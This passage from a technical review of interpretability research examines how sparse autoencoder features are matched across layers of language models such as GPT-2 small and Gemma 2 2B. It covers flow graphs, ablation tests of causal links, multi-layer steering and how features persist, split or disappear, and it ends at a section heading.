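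A feature can change a little in each layer, so every link in a chain can be correct even if the descriptions at its two ends differ. Comparing only the ends therefore doesn't fully test the links. Even so, direct matching did much better than chaining between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2. With cosine similarity, direct matching scored 20.0% and chaining scored 7.8%. At least by the judge's standard, this is evidence against the argument that short steps are safer over long distances. On Gemma, both approaches scored too low for the comparison to be informative.

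### What a test with known answers would need

Researchers can know the right answers in advance if they create the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this for a single layer by generating artificial activations from known features. Some of these features are correlated or arranged in hierarchies, as features in language models seem to be. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses 2,048 artificial concepts, some of which exist in only one of two models, and transforms the directions of the shared concepts for the second model. The same design could represent two layers, with some features that continue in a new direction, some that vanish and some that appear.

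A test of matching would also need features that split and merge, and different features that are active on the same tokens. Nobody knows how much directions rotate in real models, so the test should vary the rotation to show how much each method tolerates. Researchers should train the two dictionaries from different random starts, since Gemma Scope's shared seed may make matching easier.

Before scoring any matches, researchers would have to check which true feature, if any, each latent represents, because a dictionary can reconstruct its input fairly well without containing the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in artificial data but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features used to generate it, so no matching method could succeed with dictionaries like these.

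*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two ways to check latents against the true features. One compares each latent's decoder vector with the true directions, and the other compares when the latent is active with when each true feature is present. A fair test should use both, because the first on its own would favour methods that match by decoder vectors and the second would favour those that match by activation. The score should penalise missed matches, wrong matches, and matches for features that have vanished.

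Artificial data can't settle how well a method works on a real model, but tests on real models can also be improved. One way is to give the judge pairs with known answers, such as two separately written descriptions of the same latent, and measure how often it gets them wrong. Another is to adapt a method that Paulo and colleagues use to score descriptions, in which a language model uses a description to predict which passages will activate the latent. For matching, the model would use one latent's description to predict when its partner is active. Failed predictions would be evidence against the match, even if the two latents had similar descriptions.

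## How is a feature-flow graph built, and do its links reflect cause and effect?

A chain of residual-stream matches can show that a latent in layer 17 has no close counterpart in layer 16, but not where the latent came from. Laptev and colleagues therefore also look for an origin inside the layer. Anything in $h_L$, the stream after layer $L$, was there before the layer, came from the layer's attention or MLP update, or is a sum of parts from several of these. Laptev and colleagues compare each latent of layer $L$ with three separate dictionaries, one each for the earlier stream, the attention update and the MLP update.

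### Three scores and four origins

Take a latent in the dictionary for $h_L$, with decoder vector $d$. Its score for a source $P$ is its cosine with the closest decoder vector in that source's dictionary:

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d^{(P)}_k ,$$

where all vectors have length 1 and $P$ is the previous residual stream ($R$), the MLP output ($M$) or the attention output ($A$). The three scores together suggest one of four origins.

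| $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | both low | carried over from the previous layer |
| high | at least one high | already present, then processed by the MLP or attention |
| low | at least one high | newly made by the MLP or attention |
| low | both low | unexplained |

The boundary between high and low cosine similarity differs from layer to layer. For comparison, if the 16,384 decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope dictionary pointed in random directions, the one closest to a given feature's vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it.

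To build the graph, one moves to the best match in the previous residual stream, computes its three scores, and repeats these steps back to layer 0. The residual matches form a trunk, and the MLP and attention matches branch off it. The same search can run forwards to the last layer. The last step is to prune weak matches. For some of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut the trunk wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5 and dropped MLP and attention matches scoring below 0.15, only about twice the score expected by chance.

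Their Gemma graphs may under-represent attention. They suspect they did not train their own attention dictionaries well enough, because attention matches were active much more often in Llama Scope.

Laptev and colleagues also checked the scores against activity on web text, short stories, mathematics and Python code. They grouped active latents by which of their three matches were active on the same token, then compared the groups' scores separately for each layer and dataset. Attention scores differed significantly between latents with only an active MLP match and latents with active MLP and attention matches in 100% of these comparisons, while residual scores differed in only 67%. The attention score therefore carries information about attention activity, but a significant difference between groups doesn't mean that the score can reliably classify a single latent.

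A latent's group also changed from token to token. Latents from the attention-only group appeared in the group with both residual and attention matches with probability 0.45. A latent can therefore have several origins in use, even though comparing weights gives it only one.

### The particle-physics graph

The paper's main example starts from latent 14548 in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. This latent responds to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. The table lists some of the residual-stream latents on the graph's trunk, with shortened descriptions from Neuronpedia.

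| Layer | Latent | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403 | neglect or care in families |
| 2 | 12939 | numerical data from surveys and observations |
| 4 | 11935 | particle physics |
| 5 | 14558 | mathematical notation or scientific data |
| 6 | 2452 | dark matter detection and experiments |
| 7 | 16335 | particle-physics measurements |
| 11 | 7614 | particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
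| 16 | 10649 | metrics from particle-physics experiments |
| 17 | 8130 | gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 20 | 12523 | particle physics and the Standard Model |
| 24 | 14548 | particle physics and Standard Model parameters |

At most layers after the seventh, the residual score is high and the MLP score is low, so the feature appears to be carried over from the previous layer. Laptev and colleagues note two exceptions. At layer 7, the closest MLP latent, which responds to terms about datasets and classification, scores 0.82, while the dark matter latent in layer 6 scores 0.30. At layer 17, an MLP latent for gauge theories scores 0.79, while the residual match scores 0.48. After that, the descriptions become more theoretical, shifting from measurement toward the Standard Model.

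Laptev and colleagues call both latents processed, meaning that the MLP added something to an existing feature. This fits layer 17 better than layer 7. If the two matched directions are perpendicular, each squared score is the share of the latent's direction that the match accounts for. At layer 17, the MLP accounts for 62% and the residual stream for 23%. At layer 7, the shares are 67% and 9%, which looks more like a newly made feature. If so, the trunk below layer 7 traces a different feature, which might be why it starts with family relationships. With the cut-off of 0.5 from the steering experiments, the trunk would end at layer 17, because the residual-stream score there is only 0.48.

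### Why similar directions do not establish a cause

Each link in the graph compares the directions that two latents write, but whether the earlier latent affects the later one depends on the later latent's encoder vector. Suppose an earlier latent $i$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and a later latent $j$ has encoder vector $w_j$. If we remove latent $i$'s contribution from the stream and the layer's own updates stay the same, the input to latent $j$ changes by

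$$-\,a_i \,(w_j \cdot d_i).$$

The decoder vector of $j$ doesn't appear in this expression. Suppose $d_j = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $w_j = (0, 5/3)$, so the encoder's response to the latent's own direction is 1. An earlier latent with $d_i = (1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.8 with latent $j$, but $w_j \cdot d_i = 0$, so removing it has no direct effect. Another earlier latent with decoder vector $(-0.6, 0.8)$ has a cosine of 0 with latent $j$, but removing it lowers the input by 1.33 for each unit of activation. An encoder may well learn to ignore a direction like $d_i$ if a different feature often uses it.

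The product $w_j \cdot d_i$, one entry of the decoder-encoder product, is therefore a better guide to cause than the cosine, but it doesn't prove cause either. Kaneko and colleagues call it a potential coupling because it leaves out the biases and the TopK selection. It also leaves out whether latent $i$ is ever active.

Activity data alone can't show whether an earlier latent affects a later one. Two latents may be active on the same tokens because both depend on a third, or, as Balcells and colleagues note, through unrelated mechanisms. To test for an effect, researchers can intervene by running the model on the same text twice, once with the earlier latent and once without it. Since the input is otherwise the same, any change in the later latent is an effect of the removal.

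### Switching off the predecessor

Laptev and colleagues took 35 web texts, chose five tokens from each, and sampled up to 25 active latents per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18. Where a latent had an active matched predecessor, they subtracted that predecessor's contribution at that token,

$$h' = h - a_i d_i ,$$

from the previous residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output, and reran the model. The success rate is the share of targets that switched off, out of those with an active predecessor. They also measured the relative drop in activation, so a target that fell from 8 to 6 would score 0.25. They tried four ways of choosing what to remove:

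- **Top-1** removes the predecessor with the highest decoder cosine.
- **Top-5** removes the five closest.
- **Random** removes one of those five, chosen at random.
- **Permutation** removes the partner from a one-to-one matching.

The random choice did much worse than top-1, and the comparison is fairly demanding because the random choice also comes from the five closest latents. For targets with only an MLP or only an attention predecessor, top-1 and top-5 did about equally well. The two differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with one of the others, which suggests that top-1 misses some causes then. Laptev and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the permutation. It probably chooses the same predecessor as top-1 for many latents, as Paulo and Belrose found when they compared the two kinds of matching within a single layer.

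These success rates don't all cover the same targets. A target counts only if its chosen predecessor is active, and under top-5, only one of the five has to be active. Top-5 therefore includes many targets that top-1 leaves out, and it assigns more targets to groups with several predecessors.

The results show that the links often reflect a real causal effect, but they don't show that the model computes anything along them. If two decoder vectors are nearly the same, the later encoder will usually respond to the earlier direction too, so removing that direction lowers the later latent's input by subtraction. For an MLP predecessor, subtraction is the whole effect, because the MLP output goes into $h_L$ with no further computation. Subtraction alone should make top-1 beat the random choice, since the closest latent usually overlaps most with what the target's encoder responds to.

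### When the target survives

Many targets stayed on when Laptev and colleagues removed only one predecessor. The removal lowered the target's activation less if another predecessor was also active, and in most such cases they had to remove all the predecessors to switch the target off. When they removed only the residual predecessor of a target that also had an MLP or attention predecessor, either the other predecessor or the target switched off, about equally often. The other predecessor switching off is a sign that the MLP or attention block had been responding to the residual feature, so the two links were not independent causes.

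In many cases, when no matched predecessor was active, the target was about as likely to stay active as to switch off. When it stayed active, the graph had missed at least one cause. That cause may have been information from other tokens, since the intervention changed only one token position and attention could still bring the feature in from elsewhere. The feature may also have been spread over several earlier latents, of which the match found only one.

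Laptev and colleagues also scaled predecessors down gradually, and the target's activation fell nonlinearly. They take this as a sign of alternative pathways, but a JumpReLU latent drops abruptly to zero at its threshold, so some nonlinearity would appear even with a single pathway. Removing an MLP predecessor also sometimes seemed to activate an attention predecessor in the same layer. Attention runs before the MLP, so this can't be a causal effect at that token, and they treat it as sporadic behaviour.

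### How well correlation predicts an effect

Balcells and colleagues ran a similar test in GPT-2 small, starting from correlations instead of cosines. They encoded the residual stream, set one latent to zero, decoded, and added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. This is equivalent to subtracting $a_i d_i$, as Laptev and colleagues did. They measured the average change in a latent in the next layer.

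To cover the full range of similarity, they sorted feature pairs into ten bins by their score on each of four measures: Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity, necessity and sufficiency. For each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, they sampled ten feature pairs per bin. The average effect rose weakly with similarity on all four measures, and most weakly for Jaccard. A high correlation makes a causal link more likely, but it is weak evidence about any particular pair.

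The true relationship could be somewhat stronger than this test suggests. Balcells and colleagues measured effects in raw activation units, but latents differ widely in their largest activations. A drop of 2 could be negligible for one latent and switch another off, so these differences in scale add noise to the comparison. They also removed one latent at a time. If two latents in the same layer are each enough to activate a later latent, removing only one has no effect, so neither appears to have a causal role.

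Redundancy of this kind depends partly on the dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested latents that respond to a single token, using three families of SAE and six language models. Removing such a latent lowered the model's score for its token, but a token that depended on one latent in one family could have a backup latent in another. A link that fails an ablation test might therefore pass with a different dictionary for the same layer.

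### The causes that cosine misses

The tests so far start from a match and ask whether it is causal. Droste and colleagues also worked in the other direction, by collecting causal links and asking how many of them cosine would have found. They looked for triples in which a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the next layer's MLP output together predict a latent in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the effect on the target in units of the target's own standard deviation:

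$$A_z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)} ,$$

where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the target's activations before and after the removal, averaged over tokens where both predecessors are active. This avoids the problem of scale in the earlier test. They called an effect strong if it was at least 2 in either direction, so suppression counts too.

Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 triples (14.5%) had a strong effect. The share was 70.2% among triples whose MLP latent and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, so a high cosine is good evidence that an MLP link is causal. But 88.0% of the strong triples had a cosine below 0.7 for both predecessors, and 62.1% had one below 0.4 for both. In Gemma 3 4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22. The corresponding shares of strong triples there were 53.6%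 and 18.9%.

These figures overstate how much a flow graph misses. One link between an MLP latent and a target can appear in many triples with different residual-stream latents, so the 88% is a share of triples, not of distinct links. Droste and colleagues also selected triples in which the MLP changed the target, which excludes most features that simply pass through, where cosine matching should do best. They didn't remove the residual-stream latent to see how the target changed, so their test provides little evidence about the links from residual-stream latents to targets.

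Droste and colleagues explain the low-cosine triples as interactions, in which the earlier state determines what the MLP adds. A smaller test supports part of this explanation. Removing the residual latent strongly affected the MLP latent in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. The step from the MLP latent to the target is simpler, because again only addition lies between the MLP output and the target's encoder. The product of the MLP latent's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector might therefore have revealed many of the links that decoder cosine missed, but Droste and colleagues did not use it as a baseline.

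### Steering with matched latents

If a flow graph follows one feature through many layers, acting on the whole chain should control the model's output better than acting on a single latent. Laptev and colleagues first tried to suppress a theme, scientific concepts and entities. They chose ten latents about physics, nine of them in layers 18 to 24, built a flow graph from each, and kept the latents whose descriptions fitted the theme. The model then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated each text for the theme and for coherence, and the total score was

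$$(1 - \text{theme}) \times \text{coherence},$$

with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A text with a theme rating of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.8 would score 0.64.

Latents from the flow graphs gave better scores than the ten starting latents alone, across a range of intervention strengths. Intervening on all layers up to a given one also gave better scores than intervening on that layer alone. Laptev and colleagues suggest that many small changes disturb the model less than one large change. However, they used a single prompt in these tests. People also picked the latents by reading their descriptions, so the results don't test the matches on their own.

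Promoting a theme was harder. They started from four latents in layer 12, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and added the matched decoder vectors to every token after the prompt "I think". Intervening on several layers usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. They tried weakening the intervention in later layers, for instance by multiplying it by $e^{-0.05\,l}$ at layer $l$, which reduces it by about 40% over ten layers.

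A graph can also help identify a better layer for steering. In a small experiment on research methodology, the starting latents were all in layer 12 or later, but the best result came from matched latents in layer 5. Laptev and colleagues did not tune the settings carefully, so they don't rule out a different outcome.

A fair test has to separate the effect of using more layers from the effect of using matched latents. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) comes closer to this. It links two latents only if both are active on the same input and their decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1, and keeps the links that are more common in text with the target behaviour. It then averages the decoder vectors of the linked latents in each layer and uses the averages to steer. The table shows how much each version reduced toxic text and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a preference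 the user has expressed. A dash means the text was too garbled or repetitive to count.

| Version | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| No cosine requirement | 0.088 | – | 0.073 | 0.093 |
| Only opposing directions | 0.046 | – | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| One layer | 0.057 | – | 0.090 | 0.193 |

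Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that aligned directions and steering at several layers are both necessary. The Gemma sycophancy results support this, but the others are mixed. Dropping the cosine requirement worked slightly better for toxicity on Gemma. On Llama, steering one layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method and kept the text closer to normal. The clearest pattern is that opposing directions work worse than aligned ones, as one would expect if their effects partly cancel.

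*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) also reports that, in initial experiments with SAEs, steering a single layer balanced fluency and the intended concept better than steering several. Steering several layers worked better only in the paper's own type of transformer, where each layer removes some of the noise that earlier interventions add.

### London and fashion

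Latent 14455 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B responds to mentions of London. In earlier steering work, amplifying it too much made the model write about fashion, design and exhibitions. When Laptev and colleagues built a flow graph for this latent, they found fashion-related latents in the first half of the model and a latent for conferences in layer 17. They concluded that the London latent retains some of the meaning of its predecessors, and that flow graphs can help explain the side effects of steering. The graph for a wedding latent begins with official meetings and agreements, which may explain the wedding latent's emphasis on ceremony.

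The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A vector added at layer 12 can only affect the layers after it, so the fashion latents in earlier layers can't have produced the fashion text themselves. The explanation holds only if the London decoder vector still contains part of the fashion direction and later layers respond to that part. Removing the fashion component from the London vector and steering again would test this. If the model still wrote about fashion, the side effect would have some other cause, such as an association between London and fashion in the training text.

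### Using a later direction in earlier layers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also studied multi-layer steering, including on Gemma 2 9B, in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They wanted the model to follow a supplied text even when it contradicted what the model had learned in training. They built their graph from interventions, amplifying one latent at a time and recording which latents in the same and later layers increased most. Latents that increased in response to many others counted as key latents. Steering eight of the selected latents together worked better than steering any one of them. On one test set, steering the eight made the model give the answer in the text 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the best method that steered a much larger set of latents.

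Zhang and colleagues took one key latent from layer 28, found the latent with the most similar decoder vector in each of the other layers they examined, and steered with it. Similarity and steering effect both tended to fade with distance from layer 28. The researchers then added the layer 28 latent's decoder vector to the residual stream in earlier layers, and it steered about as well as in layer 28.

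The matched latents in nearby layers probably work for steering because they write nearly the same direction as the key latent, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. The residual stream can carry a direction forward from any layer where it is added. Successful steering in an early layer therefore shows only that later layers respond to the direction once it is present, not that the model normally represents the feature in that early layer. Based on how similarity and steering effect fall off, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the pattern mainly forms and acts in layers 26 to 29.

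Latents farther from layer 28 could also steer the model, even though their directions were less similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to computation in the intervening layers, which lets the earlier latents activate the key latent. Their graph can include such links because it records what each intervention changes, whereas a graph built from decoder cosines would omit most of them.

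## What do matched features show about change through the layers?

From one layer to the next, a feature can appear, persist, split or disappear, but counting these changes requires a rule for each. For GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues used their correlation cut-off of 0.95. A latent counts as persisting if its correlation with at least one latent in the next layer reaches the cut-off, and as disappearing if none does. It counts as appearing if its correlation with every latent in the previous layer is below the cut-off. By this rule, more than half of latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to about 80% in the later layers.

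Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers build up features that the model uses later and then drops. These counts are weak evidence for that, because the numbers of appearances and disappearances have to be roughly equal. If two latents in one layer both had a correlation of 0.95 with the same earlier latent, their correlation with each other would be at least $2 \times 0.95^2 - 1 = 0.805$, and keeping two such similar latents would do little to help an SAE trained to use few of them. Matches at this cut-off are therefore mostly one to one. Since every dictionary has 24,576 latents, each unmatched latent in one layer implies roughly one unmatched latent in the next, whether or not the model has more features in some layers than in others.

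The cut-off is also strict. A latent for long number sequences in layer 8 has a correlation of 0.82 with a latent for phone numbers in layer 9. This is too low to count as a match, though the pair could equally be described as a single feature that has narrowed.

### Where new features come from

Laptev and colleagues studied how features appear in Gemma 2 2B without using a similarity cut-off. They sampled five tokens from each of 1,000 texts and sorted the active latents into the groups described earlier, based on which of each latent's three closest matches were also active. Latents with no active match form the "from nowhere" group. A latent whose only active match is in the MLP output is probably new.

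The sizes of these groups change with depth, in roughly three stages:

- **Layers 0 to 5:** The shares are unsettled, with many latents either from nowhere or from the residual stream alone.
- **Layers 6 to 15:** The shares are fairly stable.
- **Layers 16 to 25:** The residual-only share rises. The MLP-only share has a bump around layer 18 and then falls, so later layers seem to carry over more features and make fewer new ones.

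Overall, "from nowhere" is the largest group. Laptev and colleagues attribute this to sporadic activations or matching errors. Another possible reason is that the method checks only one match per component. If the previous dictionary splits a feature between two latents, the closest one may be inactive while the other is active. Latents assigned to another group on one token also often fell into "from nowhere" on other tokens, so the group's size is not an estimate of how many features are new. The particle-physics latent in layer 7 is a more convincing example of a new feature, because it closely matches an MLP latent but not one from the previous residual stream.

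The Llama Scope dictionaries showed a similar pattern over depth, with stages at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31, and the residual-only share again rose in the last stage. The groups were more even in size than Gemma's, and Laptev and colleagues suspect that the Llama results are more accurate because they doubt the Gemma attention dictionaries. They also note that the stages resemble those in earlier research on single neurons, which divided models into the first 20% of layers, the next 40% and the last 40%. That division fits Gemma's stages well (23%, 38% and 38% of layers) but not Llama's (28%, 25% and 47%).

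In Gemma 3 4B, a newer model, Droste and colleagues looked for cases where an MLP latent strongly affects a latent in the residual stream after layer 22. When they ranked candidates by how closely the MLP latent's decoder vector matched the target's, the top 30,000 included 68% of the strong cases they had found. Ranking by the match with the earlier residual-stream latent recovered only 14%. This fits the idea that MLP blocks write many features directly, even late in the model. But Droste and colleagues selected cases in which the MLP changed the target, so these figures don't show what share of all features is new.

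### Do features combine like logic gates?

Some new features might be combinations of earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues looked for later latents with exactly two close predecessors and found cases that resemble AND and OR gates.

| Suggested gate | Two earlier latents | Later latent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the Baltic region; place names, especially in Estonia | Estonia |
| AND | animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" | lamb |
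| OR | organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | the term "Life" |
| OR | current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | the word "currently" |

In the AND examples, each earlier latent has a necessity of at least 0.999. This is incomplete evidence for an AND gate, because the later latent may still be inactive on most tokens where both earlier latents are active. Suppose that the Baltic latent is active on 1,000 tokens, the place-name latent on 800, and both on 500, and that the Estonia latent is active only on 50 of those 500. Both necessities are then 1, but the Estonia latent is active on only 10% of the tokens where both earlier latents are. The other 450 tokens might be about Riga. In that case the Estonia latent is just more specific than either earlier latent.

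The OR examples have the opposite gap. A sufficiency of 0.999 means that the "Life" latent is almost always active when either predecessor is, but it may also be active on many tokens where neither is, such as those in the name of a magazine. Confirming an OR gate would also require checking that at least one predecessor is active nearly every time the later latent is. None of the four pairwise measures includes this check or the corresponding one for AND.

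Droste and colleagues use a score that considers all three latents together. For a later latent with activation $z$ and two earlier latents $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid a, b] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid b] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z \mid a]$ is the average of $z$ over tokens where $a$ is active. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator.) They apply it to one residual-stream latent and one MLP latent, but it would work for any two. The table shows what it gives if $a$ and $b$ are independent, each has the value 1 on 10% of tokens, and each is 0 elsewhere.

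| How $z$ depends on $a$ and $b$ | $\mathbb{E}[z \mid a, b]$ | $\mathbb{E}[z \mid a]$ and $\mathbb{E}[z \mid b]$ | $\mathbb{E}[z]$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | −2.1 |
| Active on a random tenth of the AND tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.6 |

The score distinguishes AND from OR and from simple addition. But the last row, which is like the Estonia example, also gets a positive score, so a positive score doesn't establish an AND gate. A causal test would take cases where both earlier latents are active and remove each in turn. Either removal should switch the later latent off if the gate is AND, but leave it on if the gate is OR.

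### How long features persist

In GPT-2 small, a feature persists for as long as its chain of pass-through matches continues. The "panic" feature described earlier has a latent in each of layers 0 to 5, and the layer 5 latent has a correlation of 0.96 with its counterpart in layer 6, which makes six matches in a row. If half of all latents passed through at each step, independently of earlier steps, only one in 64 would last that long, or 384 of the 24,576 in the first dictionary. The true number could be much higher if some kinds of feature, such as those for particular words, pass through far more reliably than others.

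A feature can change somewhat across several layers even when each match is strong. Multiplying the six correlations gives 0.89, which is the correlation we would expect between the first and last features if the changes at each step were unrelated. If the changes all went in the same direction, the correlation could be as low as 0.40.

Balagansky and colleagues measured how well features persist in Gemma 2 2B by having GPT-4o mini rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 (different) to 3 (same). They matched features from layers 10, 12 and 20 to those in every later layer. The average rating declined gradually but stayed fairly high for about five layers, or about a fifth of Gemma's depth. The same fraction of GPT-2 small is just over two layers.

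This estimate is rough. Layer 20 has only five layers after it, so that experiment couldn't have detected a longer span. An average of 2 could mean that every pair was rated "maybe", or that half were rated the same and half different. Some of the decline may also come from the matching method. Cao and colleagues argue that comparing decoder vectors becomes unreliable between distant layers, because each dictionary learns to reconstruct a different distribution of activations. With their optimal transport method, the judge still accepted about a third of matches between Gemma's MLP dictionaries for layers 12 and 25.

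### Splitting and specialisation

A feature has split if several later latents are each active only on tokens where the original was active, and together cover most of those tokens. Each successor then has high necessity and low sufficiency. If there is only one such successor and it covers a small part of the original's tokens, the feature has become more specialised, and the rest of it may have disappeared.

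Balcells and colleagues found examples of features splitting but did not estimate how often it happens. Correlation is a poor tool for estimating this, because splitting lowers it. Each successor in an even ten-way split has a correlation of only about 0.32 with the original, by the formula given earlier. A cut-off low enough to include those successors would also include loosely related latents. For example, a latent for personal pronouns has a correlation of 0.36 with one for direct speech and thoughts.

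They therefore looked for larger groups, using two standard community detection algorithms, Louvain and Leiden. These divide a graph into groups of nodes that have more or stronger links among themselves than expected by chance. The simplest groups were chains of pass-through latents, one per layer. One chain follows the idea of an important moment from layer 6 onwards. Other groups had several latents in each layer, with similar meanings and similar decoder vectors, even though the algorithms had no access to those vectors.

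In some of the more complex groups, latents in later layers are more specialised. A latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. Similarly, a latent in layer 5 responds to "special" in several contexts, while one in layer 7 responds mainly to "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. But a group does not always correspond to one feature, and one group combined the names Allen and Adams.

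Balcells and colleagues found both examples of specialisation in graphs built from necessity. Necessity is high when the earlier latent is active wherever the later one is, so these graphs favour links from general latents to specific ones. Sufficiency favours links from specific latents to general ones, and the "Life" example can be read as two specific latents leading to a more general one. To show that features tend to specialise with depth, researchers would have to compare the number of links of each kind. They would also have to rule out effects of SAE training, because a larger SAE can replace one feature of a smaller SAE with several more specific ones, as Paulo and Belrose note.

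### Features that disappear and return

When a latent has no close match in the next layer, the model may have dropped the feature, split it or merged it with others. Balcells and colleagues favour splitting or merging because they found no sign of the missing features in what the next SAE failed to reconstruct.

A feature may also disappear and return in a later layer. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained SAEs on individual layers of Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, and applied each SAE to the other layers. They used the model's activations on the last token of each of about 26,000 exam questions. Many latents from the earliest layers were active there, but few were active in the middle of the model, and some became active again at the final layer. For example, latents for history and business stopped activating after the third layer and returned at the last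 one. Those for philosophy stayed weakly active until about layer 11. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers both represent details of specific tokens, while the middle layers process more abstract information.

Matching adjacent layers would record such a feature as two unrelated features, one that disappeared early and one that appeared at the end. Matching the first and last layers directly could reveal the connection. Cao and colleagues report direct matches of this kind, with mixed results. On Gemma, optimal transport matched layer 0 to layer 25 about as well as it matched layer 12 to layer 25, which might be expected if early features return. On GPT-2, it matched layer 0 to layer 11 less well than layer 5 to layer 11.

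The design of the Pythia experiment allows another explanation. Each SAE had only 512 latents and kept only the strongest one for each activation vector. One latent is therefore always active, and the silence in the middle layers means a few latents were strongest on nearly every question. That could happen just because the average activation vector changes with depth and, in the middle layers, points towards those few latents. The other features might still be present but weaker. Repeating the experiment with more active latents, and with each layer's average subtracted first, would help distinguish these explanations.

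### Do later layers change features more or less?

The results for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B seem to conflict, though the two main studies differ in almost every respect. In the later layers, fewer latents pass through in GPT-2 small, while more latents in Gemma come from the residual stream alone. Balagansky and colleagues also found that matched descriptions in Gemma agreed more often after layer 10.

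| | Balcells and colleagues | Laptev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers |
| Dictionaries | about 25,000 latents, penalty on activations | about 16,000 latents, JumpReLU |
| How they match latents | correlation of activations | closest decoder vector, then a check that both are active |
| Cut-off | 0.95 | none |
| What they count | every latent once | every latent active on a sampled token |

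The last difference could produce the conflict by itself. Suppose a dictionary has 20 common latents, each active on 10% of tokens, and 80 rare ones, each active on 0.1%. If all the common latents pass through to the next layer and all the rare ones disappear, 80% of the latents disappear when each is counted once. But an average token has 2 common latents active and only 0.08 rare ones, so about 4% disappear when we count active latents on sampled tokens. Late layers could therefore have many short-lived rare features and still carry over most of what is active on a typical token, though neither study counted both ways.

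**The 0.95 cut-off** is another plausible cause. If typical correlations fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.94 in later ones, the number of pass-through latents would drop sharply even though the features had barely changed. Balcells and colleagues counted matches at other cut-offs, but they combined all the layers, so their results don't show whether the late increase in turnover depends on the cut-off.

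**The model and its dictionaries** could explain the opposite trends with depth, but this has been only partly tested. Laptev and colleagues also saw the late rise in carried-over features with Llama Scope, so it is not peculiar to Gemma or its SAEs. But neither group tried its method on the other's model. Size might matter, since GPT-2 small is far smaller than the other two models. Lawson and colleagues, who trained one SAE on all layers at once, found that latents' activity was more spread out over the layers in larger Pythia models, but the share of layers in which each latent was active did not rise with size. Even if features do persist more in larger models, that wouldn't explain why the trends go in opposite directions.

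**The similarity measure** can make a large difference, according to a study of two models trained on single-cell biology data, Geneformer and scGPT. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports almost no similarity between decoder vectors in different layers. Yet in Geneformer, at least 97.4% of the features in each layer tested had a strong statistical link to some feature five or six layers later. The criterion was a pointwise mutual information above 3, where

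$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{both active})}{P(\text{first active})\,P(\text{second active})} .$$

This criterion is much easier to satisfy than a correlation of 0.95. Two latents that are each active on 1% of positions, and both active on 0.25%, would qualify with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.14. One of the strongest links connected protein modification to the regulation of blood vessel growth, which are clearly different features. The result shows that features in distant layers are related, but not that they persist. Under the same measure, links became sparser towards the later layers in scGPT but not in Geneformer, so differences between models could also account for some of the disagreement over GPT-2 and Gemma.

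The cut-off and the counting method would be the easiest explanations to test. Researchers could recount the pass-through latents in GPT-2 small separately for each layer, at several cut-offs, and then weight each latent by how often it is active. If the late increase in turnover disappeared, the results for the two models would no longer conflict.

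## Which appearances and disappearances come from the dictionaries and not the model?

Matching dictionaries tracks latents, and a latent can lose its match at the next layer while the model keeps the feature. The next dictionary may have missed the feature by chance, divided it differently, or used more or fewer latents per token. The feature may also lie in the part of the residual stream that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or its direction may have changed. In any of these cases, one continuous feature can look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

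### Training chance

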